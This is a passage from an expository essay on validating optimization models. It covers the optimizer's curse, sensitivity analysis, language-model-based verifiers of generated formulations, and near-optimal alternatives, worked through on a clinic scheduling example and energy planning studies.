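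The disappointment grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten. If the clinic's trials had a standard deviation of 10 patients a week, the average overestimates would be 8.5 and 15.4 patients a week.

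Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* that paper replaced one set of figures after a consultant noticed a mistake in them. If three templates truly serve 90, 100 and 110 patients, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen template by 5.4 patients on average, compared with 2.2 under the original figures. The original figures also shrank smoothly as the options grew further apart, as a reader would expect, so their pattern would not have revealed the mistake.

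Errors that the options share cause less bias. If both trials depend on the same forecast of how many patients will turn up, the two estimates may always be too high or too low together. The winner's estimate then averages 100, and there is no bias.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisy estimates less weight. Suppose that templates serve 100 patients on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A trial with an error of 10 gets a weight of 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2, so an estimate of 115 becomes 103. A more careful trial with an error of 5 gets a weight of 0.5, so an estimate of 108 becomes 104, and the second template is now the better choice. Ben-Haim asks where these probability distributions are supposed to come from. A clinic with records of earlier templates could estimate them, but a clinic trying something new would have to guess.

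The optimizer's curse can occur even when the objective is right and the winning plan looks ordinary, because the exaggeration is in the plan's predicted score. A reviewer should therefore read the plan and also compare its predicted score with past results.

### Using language models as reviewers

Language models can now do some of this reading. In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models write an optimization model from a text description and then check it in two ways. The structural check translates the finished model back into words and compares it with the kind of problem in the text. In the solution check, one language model puts the solver's answer into words, and another judges whether it makes sense and explains any flaws. The system then uses the comments to revise the optimization model.

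In one example, a company must decide which warehouses to open and which customers each should supply. The language model that judged the solution flagged that warehouse 5 was closed but still shipped 90 units to a customer. It traced the contradiction to a missing constraint that only open warehouses can ship. In another example, the goal is to send as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs. If the optimization model omits the rule that water entering an intermediate reservoir must also leave it, the solution fills the canals to capacity and the flows do not balance.

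Liu and colleagues measured the value of the solution check by removing it. The only language model in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and fairly old. Accuracy is the percentage of problems for which the system found the right optimum.

| Benchmark | Problems | Full system | Without solution check | Without structural check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | 96.5 | 91.8 | 91.5 |
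| Mamo ComplexLP | 211 | 66.7 | 53.1 | 55.2 |
| ComplexOR | 19 | 78.9 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 29.0 |

The drop on Mamo ComplexLP is about 29 problems, but the drop on ComplexOR is only two. On IndustryOR, whose problems come from various industries, the structural check contributed much more than the solution check. So reading the solution helps, but a reviewer still needs to read the model.

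A separate test of the checks is less convincing. Liu and colleagues took 30 IndustryOR problems, wrote a correct model for each, and made nine faulty versions of each model by randomly deleting or rewriting variables and constraints. They report that the solution check had a precision of 93% on easy problems, 91% on medium ones and 86% on hard ones. Since 270 of the 300 models were corrupted, rejecting every model would have given a precision of 90%. Random damage is also unlike the mistakes that people and language models usually make. Some deletions produce obvious nonsense, and others remove a constraint that had no effect on the optimum, so the error can't be seen in the solution.

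Their test on errors that language models actually made is more informative. The solution check caught 95% of errors in variables and 94% in objectives, but only 79% in constraints and 72% in parameters (the numbers in the optimization model). Parameter errors may be even harder to catch in large problems, because the system then inspects a small version of the model with invented data. A wrong entry in the real data, like Dantzig's vinegar, would not appear in that version.

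In this test, an "objective error" is a mismatch between the model and the text, so it is a formulation error. The judge is told to decide whether a better solution exists and whether the solution meets the constraints in the description. If the clinic manager asked in the memo for as many patients as possible, 160 short appointments passes both checks. The benchmarks also count the answer that follows from the text as correct, so they cannot measure whether a language model would notice a goal error. Someone could instead ask the language model who might object to the plan, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

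### Repairing one absurdity at a time

The main objection to inspection is that a reviewer who repairs a model until its plan looks plausible may stop while the objective is still wrong. Dantzig stopped correcting his model when it recommended molasses. Had he kept going, he would presumably have reached a plausible menu, but the objective could still have been wrong.

The repairs also weaken the evidence. A sensible plan on the first attempt is some reason to trust the model, but it is a weaker reason after ten repairs, because the reviewer would have kept repairing until one appeared. Each round removes mistakes that the reviewer can see, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones they can't. Pala and colleagues make the related point that developers who assess their own work judge the model with the same beliefs they used to build it.

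But a surprising plan may be right, and a manager who rejects every schedule that differs from last year's will learn nothing from the computer. Pala and colleagues quote Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, who held that social systems generally don't behave as people assume.

One argument for repairs is that each can record a real requirement. If every acceptable plan meets a new constraint, adding it excludes only unacceptable plans, so the best plan remains available. The doctor's patients should not eat 200 bouillon cubes, and a model that includes this fact describes their needs better. Even an unfinished series of repairs leaves a more complete specification than the first draft.

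I think this defense succeeds only for repairs that state the underlying requirement.

"Everyone who needs 45 minutes gets a long appointment" is a requirement, while "at least 20 long appointments" is a guess at what would look reasonable. If 40 patients need 45 minutes, the requirement leads to 40 long appointments and 40 short ones. Similarly, a limit on salt would have done more than Dantzig's cap on bouillon.

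A wrong objective stays wrong even when the constraints are true, and the solver will still move toward whichever bad plan remains feasible. Designers who tune an AI system's reward by trial and error face the same difficulty. One precaution is to write down the reason for each repair, so that others can challenge it, and to show the final plan to someone who saw none of the earlier ones. According to Lane, Gass similarly tied validation to the confidence of people who were not involved in building the model.

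## What can sensitivity analysis show that a single solution cannot?

The clinic's schedule of 100 short and 20 long appointments looks sensible, but its objective still counts only patients. Solving the model again with a slightly higher minimum for long appointments reveals this. If the manager requires 21 long appointments instead of 20, the best schedule has 97 short ones, and the score drops from 120 to 118. An extra long appointment lowers the score, so the schedule includes 20 only because the manager requires them.

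Sensitivity analysis is the study of how an optimum changes when the numbers in the model change. Most linear programming software reports some of these changes along with the solution. People normally use these figures to answer what-if questions about a model they trust, such as whether to hire another doctor, but the figures can also expose a mistake in the model.

### Exchange rates in the clinic model

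| Change to the model | Short | Long | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 120 | |
| One more doctor-hour | 104 | 20 | 124 | +4 |
| One more required long appointment | 97 | 21 | 118 | −2 |

The shadow price of a doctor-hour is four patients. The shadow price of the minimum is two, because loosening it from 20 to 19 raises the score by two. Both prices appear in a rearrangement of the objective:

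x + y = 4(0.25x + 0.75y) − 2y

The expression in brackets is the number of doctor-hours used, which is at most 40, and y is at least 20. Therefore, no schedule can score more than 4 × 40 − 2 × 20 = 120, so the prices also prove that the schedule is optimal.

Each shadow price holds only over a certain range. An extra doctor-hour lets the clinic see four more patients as long as it already has at least 15 hours, because with fewer it can't fit in the 20 required long appointments. Requiring one more long appointment reduces the number of patients seen by two, until the minimum reaches 53⅓ and long appointments fill all 40 hours.

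The weights in the objective have ranges too. Raising the weight of a long appointment, with or without the minimum, adds no long appointments to the schedule until the weight reaches three, the tipping point described earlier. The tipping point equals the ratio of the two durations, so it would fall to two if a long appointment took half an hour. A standard sensitivity report covers changes to only one number at a time, so it would not show that the tipping point depends on the durations.

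### Finding a goal error in an exchange rate

A manager who dislikes one of these rates should first check the facts it depends on. If a long appointment doesn't take 45 minutes, the mistake is in the data.

If the durations are right, the values assigned to the appointments may still be wrong. The manager may believe that one patient with a 45-minute problem matters more than three patients who need a prescription renewed. If so, the objective ranks schedules in the wrong order. The manager has then found a goal error, because the model implements the manager's memo correctly.

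This judgment applies only to schedules close to the current one. The manager might value the twenty-first long appointment at five short ones but the fiftieth at nothing, because few patients need that much time. The objective would still undervalue the twenty-first. If the manager instead values a long appointment at two short ones, the rate gives no reason to change the weights, though it shows the trade-off required to meet the minimum of 20.

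A shadow price of zero can also be a sign that the objective leaves something out. In the earlier example with a nurse who makes follow-up calls, the objective ignores the calls, so the nurse's ten hours have a shadow price of zero. In the model, the clinic could send the nurse home without lowering the objective value. A manager who pays the nurse to make those calls will probably disagree that the hours are worthless, even though a schedule with 50 calls would have looked fine. A zero doesn't prove that the objective is wrong, though, because any resource in surplus also has a shadow price of zero.

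Sensitivity analysis can only vary numbers that the model contains. The clinic model has no number for urgency, so its shadow prices can't show that the receptionist may turn away urgent patients.

### When a shadow price is not unique

Reported shadow prices can be misleading at a degenerate vertex. An example is the earlier clinic model with no minimum and a booking limit of 160 appointments, where the optimum is still 160 short appointments.

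With 41 doctor-hours, the score is still 160 because the booking system is full. With 39, it falls to 156. So an extra hour is worth nothing, while a lost hour costs four patients. Any number p from 0 to 4 is a valid shadow price, because the following holds for every schedule that meets the constraints:

x + y ≤ p(0.25x + 0.75y) + (1 − p/4)(x + y) ≤ 40p + 160(1 − p/4) = 160

Each choice of p splits the credit differently between the hours and the booking limit, and each proves that 160 is the best possible score. A solver reports only one value of p. The simplex method gives p = 0 or p = 4, depending on which description of the corner it stops at, and an interior-point method may give a value in between.

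The choice also affects the reported loss in score from requiring a long appointment, which is p/2. If the solver reports p = 0, requiring one appears to leave the score unchanged. In fact, it leaves room for only 157 short appointments and lowers the score by two. A manager looking for an unacceptable exchange rate would miss this one. Solving the model again at 39 and 41 hours, and once more with a required long appointment, avoids the problem because it compares actual scores.

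### Turning sensitivity analysis into tests

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, use the same theory to check optimization models that language models write from text descriptions. A generated model can run without errors and still represent the wrong problem, and its users usually have no correct answer to compare it with. Li and Hai compare this to an operations researcher reviewing a junior colleague's model. The researcher might ask whether doubling the budget improves the plan, and can know some of the ways a correct model must respond without knowing the correct optimum.

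The method first labels each number in the description by type. A capacity is an upper limit, such as 40 doctor-hours. A requirement is a lower limit, such as 20 long appointments. A rate is the amount of something that one unit uses or supplies, such as 0.75 hours per long appointment. The other types are costs, rewards and ratios (required shares of a total). The method also records which activity each number belongs to and whether the objective is to be maximized or minimized. Software then changes the numbers, solves the model again and compares the scores.

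| Test | Change | What a correct model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raise or lower one number | More capacity never worsens the score, and a higher requirement never improves it |
| Curvature | Try three evenly spaced values of a limit | In a maximization, the middle score is at least the average of the other two |
| Resource cut to zero | Set a capacity to zero | Have no feasible plan, if a reference model has none |
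| Prohibitive cost | Make one activity extremely expensive or slow | Score the same as if the activity were banned |
| All requirements at zero | Remove every requirement from a pure cost problem | Cost exactly nothing |
| Exchange | Swap all the numbers of two interchangeable activities | Keep the same score |

The direction test works because raising a capacity leaves every old plan feasible, so the best score can only stay the same or improve. The curvature test checks for diminishing returns. With the booking limit of 160, the scores at 39, 40 and 41 hours are 156, 160 and 160, so the score at 40 hours is above 158, the average of the other two. This test allows fractional appointments because returns may not diminish this way when a model requires whole numbers.

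The prohibitive-cost test relies on an activity dropping out of the optimum completely at some finite cost. In the original clinic model, a short appointment adds less to the score per hour than a long one once it takes more than 0.75 hours. Beyond that length, the best score is 53⅓, the same as if the clinic offered no short appointments. The reverse test, setting an activity's reward to zero, doesn't work in a maximization, because an activity with no reward may still make a rewarded one possible.

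Setting all nutritional requirements to zero in Stigler's diet problem makes buying no food the cheapest diet, so any other answer reveals a mistake. The exchange test applies to the original clinic model because short and long appointments play the same role there. Swapping 0.25 and 0.75 produces 160 long appointments instead of 160 short ones, with the same score.

Most of the tests have conditions. For example, the prohibitive-cost test applies only if some feasible plan omits the activity. On the benchmark models, the full set needed about 25 solver runs, which took 0.014 seconds per model.

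### A faulty model with the right answer

Suppose the clinic's memo gives 40 doctor-hours, a minimum of 20 long appointments and a booking system that holds at most 120 appointments. A language model writes the last constraint the wrong way round:

maximize x + y
subject to 0.25x + 0.75y ≤ 40, y ≥ 20, x + y ≥ 120

The faulty model's optimum is 100 short and 20 long appointments, the same as the correct model's, so neither reading the schedule nor comparing its score with the correct answer will reveal the fault. But on a day with 44 doctor-hours, the faulty model would book 136 appointments in a system that can hold only 120.

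The direction test raises the booking limit from 120 to 130. The correct model still scores 120, because the clinic has no more doctor-hours. The faulty model now requires at least 130 appointments, more than the doctors can provide, so it has no feasible plan. Extra capacity cannot make a correct model infeasible, so this model must be wrong.

The next test is to set the booking limit to zero. A correct model then has no feasible plan, because the clinic must book at least 20 long appointments but can't book any. The faulty model still returns its schedule of 120 appointments, so it fails this test too.

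Li and Hai prove that their tests are sound, meaning that every correct model passes them in exact arithmetic. A failure therefore proves that the model does not match the typed numbers, and shows which number is involved. If the types are right, the model has a formulation error.

Passing the direction test does not prove that an optimization model is correct, because a wrong model can also respond as expected. Suppose the language model had left out the booking limit. Changing the limit would then have no effect on the score, but the optimization model would still pass because a correct one with spare capacity behaves the same way. Setting the limit to zero would expose the omission, but only if someone has a reference model that shows the problem should become infeasible.

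### Why a threshold cannot replace proof

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had already used a solver to look for missing constraints and objective terms. A language model lists the constraints it expects, and the software drastically changes the number behind each one, multiplying capacities by 0.001 and demands by 100. If the score moves by less than 5%, ReLoop treats the constraint as probably missing and requests a repair. A change between 5% and 30% counts as uncertain and does not trigger a repair. A larger change, or an infeasible model, counts as evidence that the constraint is present.

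ReLoop would catch the faulty clinic model, flagging the booking limit because changing it from 120 to 0.12 has no effect on the schedule. But ReLoop can also flag a correct model. Suppose the booking system can hold 200,000 appointments and the language model writes this constraint correctly. Multiplying the limit by 0.001 leaves room for 200 appointments, which is still more than the doctors can provide, so the score does not change and ReLoop flags the constraint.

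Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this. Any threshold above zero flags the correct clinic model, because its score doesn't change. A threshold of zero flags nothing, because no change is smaller than zero. Li and Hai use this argument to prove that no threshold is both sound and useful. A more extreme multiplier doesn't help either, because cutting a capacity to zero has no effect if the optimal plan never uses that resource.

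They found such a case in a model of a bakery chain that must choose which of three depots to open. The cheapest plan opens two and costs $2,760 a week. Their version of ReLoop's test flagged the model, even though it was correct, because cutting the closed depot's capacity did not change that cost.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. ReLoop allows at most three rounds of repair, because repeated changes can damage a correct model, and it undoes any repair that moves the score by more than 4%. On MAMO-ComplexLP, a benchmark of 203 problems, the perturbation tests and the repairs they prompted corrected 11 models by Claude Opus 4.6 and broke two that had been correct, raising accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%. On 190 harder retail problems, ReLoop as a whole raised accuracy from 22.6% to 31.1%, but all of that gain came from asking the language model to work in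 stages. The perturbation tests didn't help there because most of the remaining incorrect models still produced plausible responses.

Discarding flagged models does more harm. On another benchmark, MAMO EasyLP, Li and Hai generated eight models per problem and took the most common answer, which was right 43.6% of the time. Removing the models that the threshold test flagged reduced accuracy to 29.8%.

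### How many errors the tests caught

Li and Hai first ran their tests on 326 reference models they built from the published annotations of the NL4OPT benchmark. Their tests flagged none of the models, while the threshold tester flagged 54.9%. The threshold tester was their own version of ReLoop's detector without the repair step, so 54.9% is not the error rate of the complete ReLoop system.

They then made 6,947 faulty models by inserting one error at a time. The table gives the percentage of these models that each method flagged, for eight of the 11 kinds of error. "No reference" means the tests could use only the faulty model and the typed numbers.

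| Error | Tests with reference | Tests, no reference | Threshold tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct models) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.4 |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| Constraint omitted | 42.9 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4 | 16.5 | 62.9 |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2 | 19.9 | 89.8 |
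| One number ten times too large | 38.8 | 38.5 | 78.4 |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |

The threshold tester flagged 54.9% of correct models and hardly more of those with a reversed objective, so its figures are less impressive than they look.

With a reference model, Li and Hai's tests caught 56.1% of the errors in the five main categories (the first five in the table). The success rate depended heavily on whether a test's conditions held. For a partly different set of errors, including omitted constraints and numbers the language model had hard-coded, the tests caught 70.0% when the software could confirm the conditions and 23.5% when it could not. When the conditions were confirmed, the tests caught every omitted constraint.

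Benchmarks that compare only optimal values would count the faulty clinic model as correct. Among the errors that the tests can catch according to Li and Hai's theory, 1,321 left the optimal value unchanged, so these benchmarks would have missed them all. The tests caught 40.4% of them.

The detection rates measured with a correct reference model are an upper limit on what a user should expect, because someone who already has a correct model rarely needs to check another. Without a reference, the detection rate across all the faulty models fell from 44.5% to 29.2%. Omitted constraints became undetectable because a missing constraint leaves nothing in the model to test.

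On a panel of 132 faulty optimization models and 60 correct ones, the tests caught 47.7% of the faulty models. A language model acting as a judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, caught 93.2% by majority vote over five runs per model, but it also rejected 11.7% of the correct ones. Most of the models it wrongly rejected allowed fractions where the reference models did too. The tests rejected none of the correct models, but this is little evidence of their accuracy because Li and Hai had chosen those models from ones that passed. They suggest acting first on the failures that the tests prove and then reviewing the judge's verdicts.

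### Errors in reading the description

A person or a program has to assign the types. Li and Hai had a language model extract the numbers and their types from the description. The language model then wrote the optimization model, referring to each number by a label so that the software could identify which numbers to change.

The guarantee against false alarms then depends on the extracted types being correct. Suppose the language model labels the 0.75 hours for a long appointment as a capacity. Raising a capacity should never lower the score, so the direction test treats any drop as an error. But longer appointments leave less time for short ones, so raising this number lowers the score and the test flags a correct model.

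This happened often with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. On NL4OPT, it produced 562 optimization models with the right optimal value, and the tests flagged 155 of them. Li and Hai had a language model examine all 155, and people then checked the uncertain cases, every apparent violation, and a sample of the rest.

| What the examination found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The flag identified a real error | 5 | 3.2% |
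| The flag was mistaken, but the model had another error | 31 | 20.0% |
| The flag was mistaken and the model was correct | 119 | 76.8% |

Altogether, 23.2% of the flags led to a model with a real structural defect. These flags were useful because each of the models had the right answer and would have passed an ordinary benchmark. But the reviewers deserve most of the credit, because they found the 31 other errors while investigating mistaken flags.

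Li and Hai cut false alarms, which are flags on models with the right optimal value, from 155 to 13 by skipping a test when the model used a number in a way that contradicted the type extracted for it. The share of flagged models that had a wrong optimal value rose from 62.7% to 92.0%, but the tests caught only 15.9% of the models with wrong values, down from 27.6%.

### Errors that no such test can detect

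Li and Hai also prove that their tests cannot detect some errors, such as multiplying the whole objective by a positive number. If the clinic model counts two points per patient instead of one, every score doubles, but the best schedule is the same under both scorings, however the hours or appointments change. Li and Hai call this error harmless because it never changes the plan. But it doubles the shadow price of a doctor-hour, which could mislead a manager who uses that price to decide whether to pay for overtime.

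Sensitivity analysis can also miss a mistaken constraint that never binds during the tests. A language model might invent a limit of 100,000 appointments, which makes no difference unless a test gives the clinic enough doctor-hours to reach it. More extreme tests would reveal some of these constraints, but any finite set of tests could miss others.

Tests that change only one coefficient also miss most unit errors in it. Suppose the model multiplies the duration of a long appointment by 0.1, so that 0.75 hours becomes 0.075. Raising the duration still lowers the score, and making it enormous still removes long appointments from the plan. The tests produce the expected responses because a unit error only rescales the tested values. Their order stays the same, evenly spaced values stay evenly spaced, and zero remains zero.

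The exchange test can catch this error because it compares two activities. Without a minimum, the faulty model books 533⅓ long appointments. When the two durations are swapped, it reads the long appointment's new duration of 0.25 hours as 0.025 and books 1,600. A correct model would score 160 both times. But if only long appointments had a minimum, the test would not apply, because the two activities would no longer be interchangeable. In the experiments, the tests caught 38.8% of tenfold errors, nearly all through exchange. A receptionist reading the plan would still catch this error.

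The bakery example also shows that the two checks can catch different mistakes. When Li and Hai swapped one depot's capacity with a store's requirement, the tests identified both numbers. When they deleted the rule that this depot must be open to ship, the tests found nothing. The weekly cost fell by the depot's $610 operating cost, to $2,150. Reading the plan, as Liu and colleagues' solution check does, could reveal this mistake, because the plan would show a closed depot shipping goods.

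### Other ways to combine a solver with a language model

A solver can also produce concrete questions for a language model to answer. For each constraint, *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) finds one plan that satisfies it with room to spare, one that meets it exactly and one that breaks it. A language model reads the original description and judges whether each plan is allowed. If its answers disagree with the constraint, the constraint may be wrong.

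In one example, a timber company can store 200,000 units, but the faulty model divides this by 10,000 and allows only 20. The solver produces a plan with 21 units in storage, which exceeds that limit. The language model finds nothing in the description that forbids the plan, and this disagreement exposes the error. To check the objective, the software gives the language model every value in the optimal plan except one and prompts it to work out the missing value.

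Passing every check here is some evidence that a model is correct, unlike passing Li and Hai's tests. Averaged over four benchmarks with GPT-4o, 91.5% of the models that passed every check had the right answer, compared with 65.5% of all the models that the system chose. But only 34.2% of the correct models passed every check. With DeepSeek's R1 in place of GPT-4o, 78.5% of the models that passed every check had the right answer. These averages are rough because one of the four benchmarks has only 17 problems.

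The checks fail when the language model misreads the description in the same way while writing the optimization model and while answering questions about it. In one case, it misinterpreted "start time" in a shift-scheduling problem, and every check passed. The questions also come from the finished optimization model, so they may not cover something it leaves out.

Other systems add further checks. *OptiLoop* (2026) extends ReLoop's approach to optimization models that must coordinate with one another. *TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model resolve ambiguities in the description before it writes any mathematics. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses several language models as specialist auditors. Experts labeled 6,292 AI-written optimization models for that study. Among those with the right optimal value, up to 31.1% still had structural errors, depending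 on which language model wrote them. The auditors raised no alarm on 85.3% of correct optimization models.

### A goal error in the description passes

All these checks compare an optimization model with its description, so they can't detect the goal error in the clinic manager's original memo. If a language model correctly translates that memo into an optimization model, the scores with 39, 40 and 41 hours are 156, 160 and 164, which pass the direction and curvature tests. Making short appointments extremely slow gives the same score as banning them, and swapping the two durations leaves the score at 160. The optimization model therefore passes every applicable test even though its solution includes no long appointments.

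Resolving ambiguities would not help, because the memo is clear. A better language model would not help either if it only translates the memo. When Li and Hai replaced Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-V4-flash, the share of NL4OPT problems solved on the first attempt rose from 35.1% to 82.4%. As formulation errors become rarer, goal errors will probably account for a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

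The same solver runs used to test for formulation errors could also help a manager find an error in the goal. Software could show the manager that an extra doctor-hour adds four short appointments, and that a long appointment would have to count as three patients before the schedule included any. Li and Hai's tests don't include showing these rates to anyone for approval, and their experiments don't measure how often a manager would notice a wrong one.

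## Do near-optimal alternatives reveal what the model left out?

The exchange rates in a sensitivity report describe small changes to one schedule. A manager may find it easier to compare whole schedules, which a solver can generate. A near-optimal alternative is a schedule that scores almost as well as the optimum but is very different from it. If people who know the clinic clearly prefer such a schedule to the optimum, the objective probably omits or undervalues something.

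### Brill's argument

E. Downey Brill, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, argued for examining near-optimal plans in his 1979 paper *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*. Multiobjective models, which track several objectives at once, were then attracting a lot of attention. In these models, a plan is inferior if another feasible plan does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Analysts normally choose from the remaining plans, which form the noninferior frontier. Brill objected that if a model omits something important, the plan that is best in practice may be among the inferior ones.

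Suppose the clinic's manager tracks both the number of patients and the doctor-hours used. The frontier then includes 80 short appointments in 20 hours, 120 in 30 hours and 160 in 40 hours. No schedule on the frontier includes a long appointment, because replacing it with a short one would serve the same number of patients in less time. Adding a second objective helps only if it is the missing one, and Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) note in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* that at least one objective is usually missing.

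### Hop, Skip and Jump

In 1982 the same three researchers published a method for finding the overlooked plans, which they called Hop, Skip and Jump. The title of their article, *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, became the name of the whole approach, usually shortened to MGA. *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2019) sets out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

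1. Find an optimal plan.
2. Decide how much of the score to give up. This allowance is the slack.
3. Add a constraint that every later plan must reach the reduced score.
4. Replace the objective, so that the solver minimizes the total amount of every activity used in earlier plans.
5. Solve again, add any new activities to the list, and repeat until the plans stop changing much.

The clinic's optimum uses only short appointments. If the manager accepts 10% fewer patients, the next problem is therefore:

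minimize x
subject to x + y ≥ 144, 0.25x + 0.75y ≤ 40, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

Seeing 144 patients in short appointments takes 36 hours, which leaves four. Turning a short appointment into a long one takes another half hour, so the clinic can convert eight of them. The solver returns 136 short appointments and 8 long ones. Other amounts of slack give other schedules:

| Slack | Fewest patients accepted | Short | Long |
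|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 5% | 152 | 148 | 4 |
| 10% | 144 | 136 | 8 |
| 25% | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 40 |

With only two activities, the method soon runs out of ways to seek a different schedule. At 10% slack, the third round minimizes x + y, and all schedules with exactly 144 patients tie for the minimum. The solver might return 144 short appointments and leave four doctor-hours unused.

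Brill, Chang and Hopkins tried the method on a land-use model from a regional planning commission. The variables were the number of acres in each region to devote to each use. The method produced plans that performed well on all the modeled objectives but had very different patterns of land use. For a hypothetical land-use problem, Chang and colleagues report that the alternatives also differed on an issue that the model left out. Brill's argument requires such differences, but the researchers already knew what the issue was, so the result doesn't show that a planner comparing the maps would have discovered it.

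### Putting a price on the omission

A manager who prefers 136 short and 8 long appointments to the optimum gives up 24 short appointments for 8 long ones. To the manager, each long appointment must be worth more than three short ones on average, although the objective weights the two equally. If the manager then rejects the schedule with 100 short and 20 long appointments, the next 12 long ones must be worth less than three short ones each, on average. No fixed weight fits both choices, which suggests that the model should include the number of patients who need 45 minutes.

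*Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition* (Finke, Esser and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally that a near-optimal plan found this way is also an optimum of the original model with an extra term in its objective. In an energy market, the term is the subsidy or penalty that would lead profit-seeking investors to build that plan. For the clinic, it is a bonus of two points for each long appointment. The bonus raises the weight of a long appointment to the tipping point of three, which makes the schedule of 136 and 8 one of many tied optima.

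However, the manager might like the schedule of 136 and 8 only because seeing 160 patients exhausts the doctors, and not care about long appointments. The odd schedule with 144 short appointments and four idle hours can settle this. If the manager likes it just as much, the omitted attribute is probably the doctors' workload.

Some omissions can be found without allowing any slack in the objective. In the earlier example of a nurse who makes follow-up calls, an interior-point solver reported a plausible schedule with about 50 calls. With zero slack, Hop, Skip and Jump would return a schedule with the same 160 appointments and no calls. The two schedules have equal scores, so the objective clearly ignores the calls. Real models can have many such ties. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), which applies the method to switching power lines on and off, says that even zero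 slack would probably leave many possible networks, because many arrangements of lines can support the same generators and demand.

The method might even help show that the model left out urgency, which neither the totals nor the shadow prices could reveal. Suppose the model has a yes-or-no variable for each of the 30 people who want one of the 20 long appointments. The second list would contain the ten people missing from the first, plus ten of the original 20, with the same score. A receptionist who knows the patients may notice that an urgent case is on one list but not the other. If the model contains only the totals x and y, the method can't produce these lists, however much slack it is allowed.

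### What energy planners have found

Energy researchers have readily adopted the method. Their models usually minimize the cost of a future energy system, but people care about more than cost. Sinha (2024), in *Diverse Solutions in Energy System Optimization*, gives the example of a cheapest plan that adds nuclear power, which the public may not accept. *G-ORACLE* (2026) cites work in which near-optimal plans revealed a trade-off between low cost and fairness among regions.

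Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, compared six studies of energy systems in Europe and the western United States. Among plans costing up to 2% more than the cheapest, wind capacity could differ from the cheapest plan's by up to 47% of that plan's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by up to 68%. Cost therefore barely distinguishes among very different systems. This doesn't prove that the cheapest plan is bad, but a small error in a cost forecast, or a modest concern that the model omits, could change which plan is best.

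There is better evidence that cost alone is the wrong objective. Lombardi and colleagues cite attempts to reconstruct the history of Britain's energy system, in which real decisions departed substantially from the cheapest plans, mainly because decision-makers valued certain features more than the savings. The cheapest plans also tend to crowd wind farms into a few of the windiest places, an extreme that a reviewer might catch by reading the optimal plan.

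In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) studied how Ruhr University Bochum, a German university that uses about as much energy as 12,000 households, could decarbonize its supply by 2045. They first asked 16 of the people affected, including managers, students, staff and energy experts, what mattered to them. They derived 11 measurable attributes from the answers, only two of which were costs. The others included the number of staff needed to run the equipment, the campus land it would occupy and the number of truck deliveries.

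The researchers then generated 691 plans with slack from 1% to 30%. Some runs pushed the use of a single technology up or down, as earlier studies had done. Others pushed groups of technologies that strongly affect one of the 11 attributes, and these runs produced a wider range of staffing needs and land use. In a second round of interviews, participants explained how they would trade the attributes against one another, and software used their answers to rank all the plans. Two people answered jointly, so there were 11 rankings. No plan came first in all of them, and there was no clear consensus.

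In this study, most of the omitted attributes came up in interviews before anyone had seen an alternative. The alternatives showed how much each attribute could improve for a given increase in cost. At least one more omission came up in the later interviews. The model measured the diversity of energy sources, but one participant said this was not enough without diverse suppliers.

It is less clear whether decision-makers use such plans. The Bochum participants helped rank options but did not choose one to build. Bergup and colleagues discuss four earlier studies that tried to connect near-optimal plans with stakeholders' concerns, but only two involved real stakeholders. Lombardi and colleagues call for more field trials and say that most energy transition studies still report a single cheapest plan for each of a few scenarios.

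### How much slack?

Energy studies commonly allow a slack of 2% to 20%. Lombardi and colleagues think the British evidence and recent pilot studies support this range only narrowly. They recommend stating the slack openly and testing smaller and larger values, as Bergup and colleagues did.

The clinic example suggests a deeper problem, which is that the best solution may be too far from the model's optimum for the search to find. If 40 patients need long appointments, the best schedule has 40 long and 40 short ones. It serves 80 people, half as many as the model's optimum, so a search with 20% slack would never find it. The manager would see only schedules with up to 16 long appointments, and might choose the best of these even though all of them are poor. However, the manager would still be right to prefer more long appointments, and one who always chose the schedule with the most long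 appointments allowed would have good reason to increase the slack.

A reversed sign in the objective is worse. If the computer minimizes the number of patients, the optimum is an empty schedule with a score of zero. The range that counts as near-optimal is a percentage of that score, so it is also zero, and the empty schedule has no near-optimal alternatives. Near-optimal alternatives work best when the objective is mostly right and the missing attribute can be improved with little loss in the objective. This is often true of cost in energy planning, but nobody can assume it of an objective they are checking.

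### Too many directions and too many plans

The Bochum model had 13 technologies, so maximizing and minimizing the use of each took 26 runs per level of slack. There are 8,192 ways to push all 13 up or down at once, and a preferred plan might depend on a particular combination. Van de Laar (2025), in *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models*, notes that existing methods often explore the possibilities unevenly and return redundant plans.

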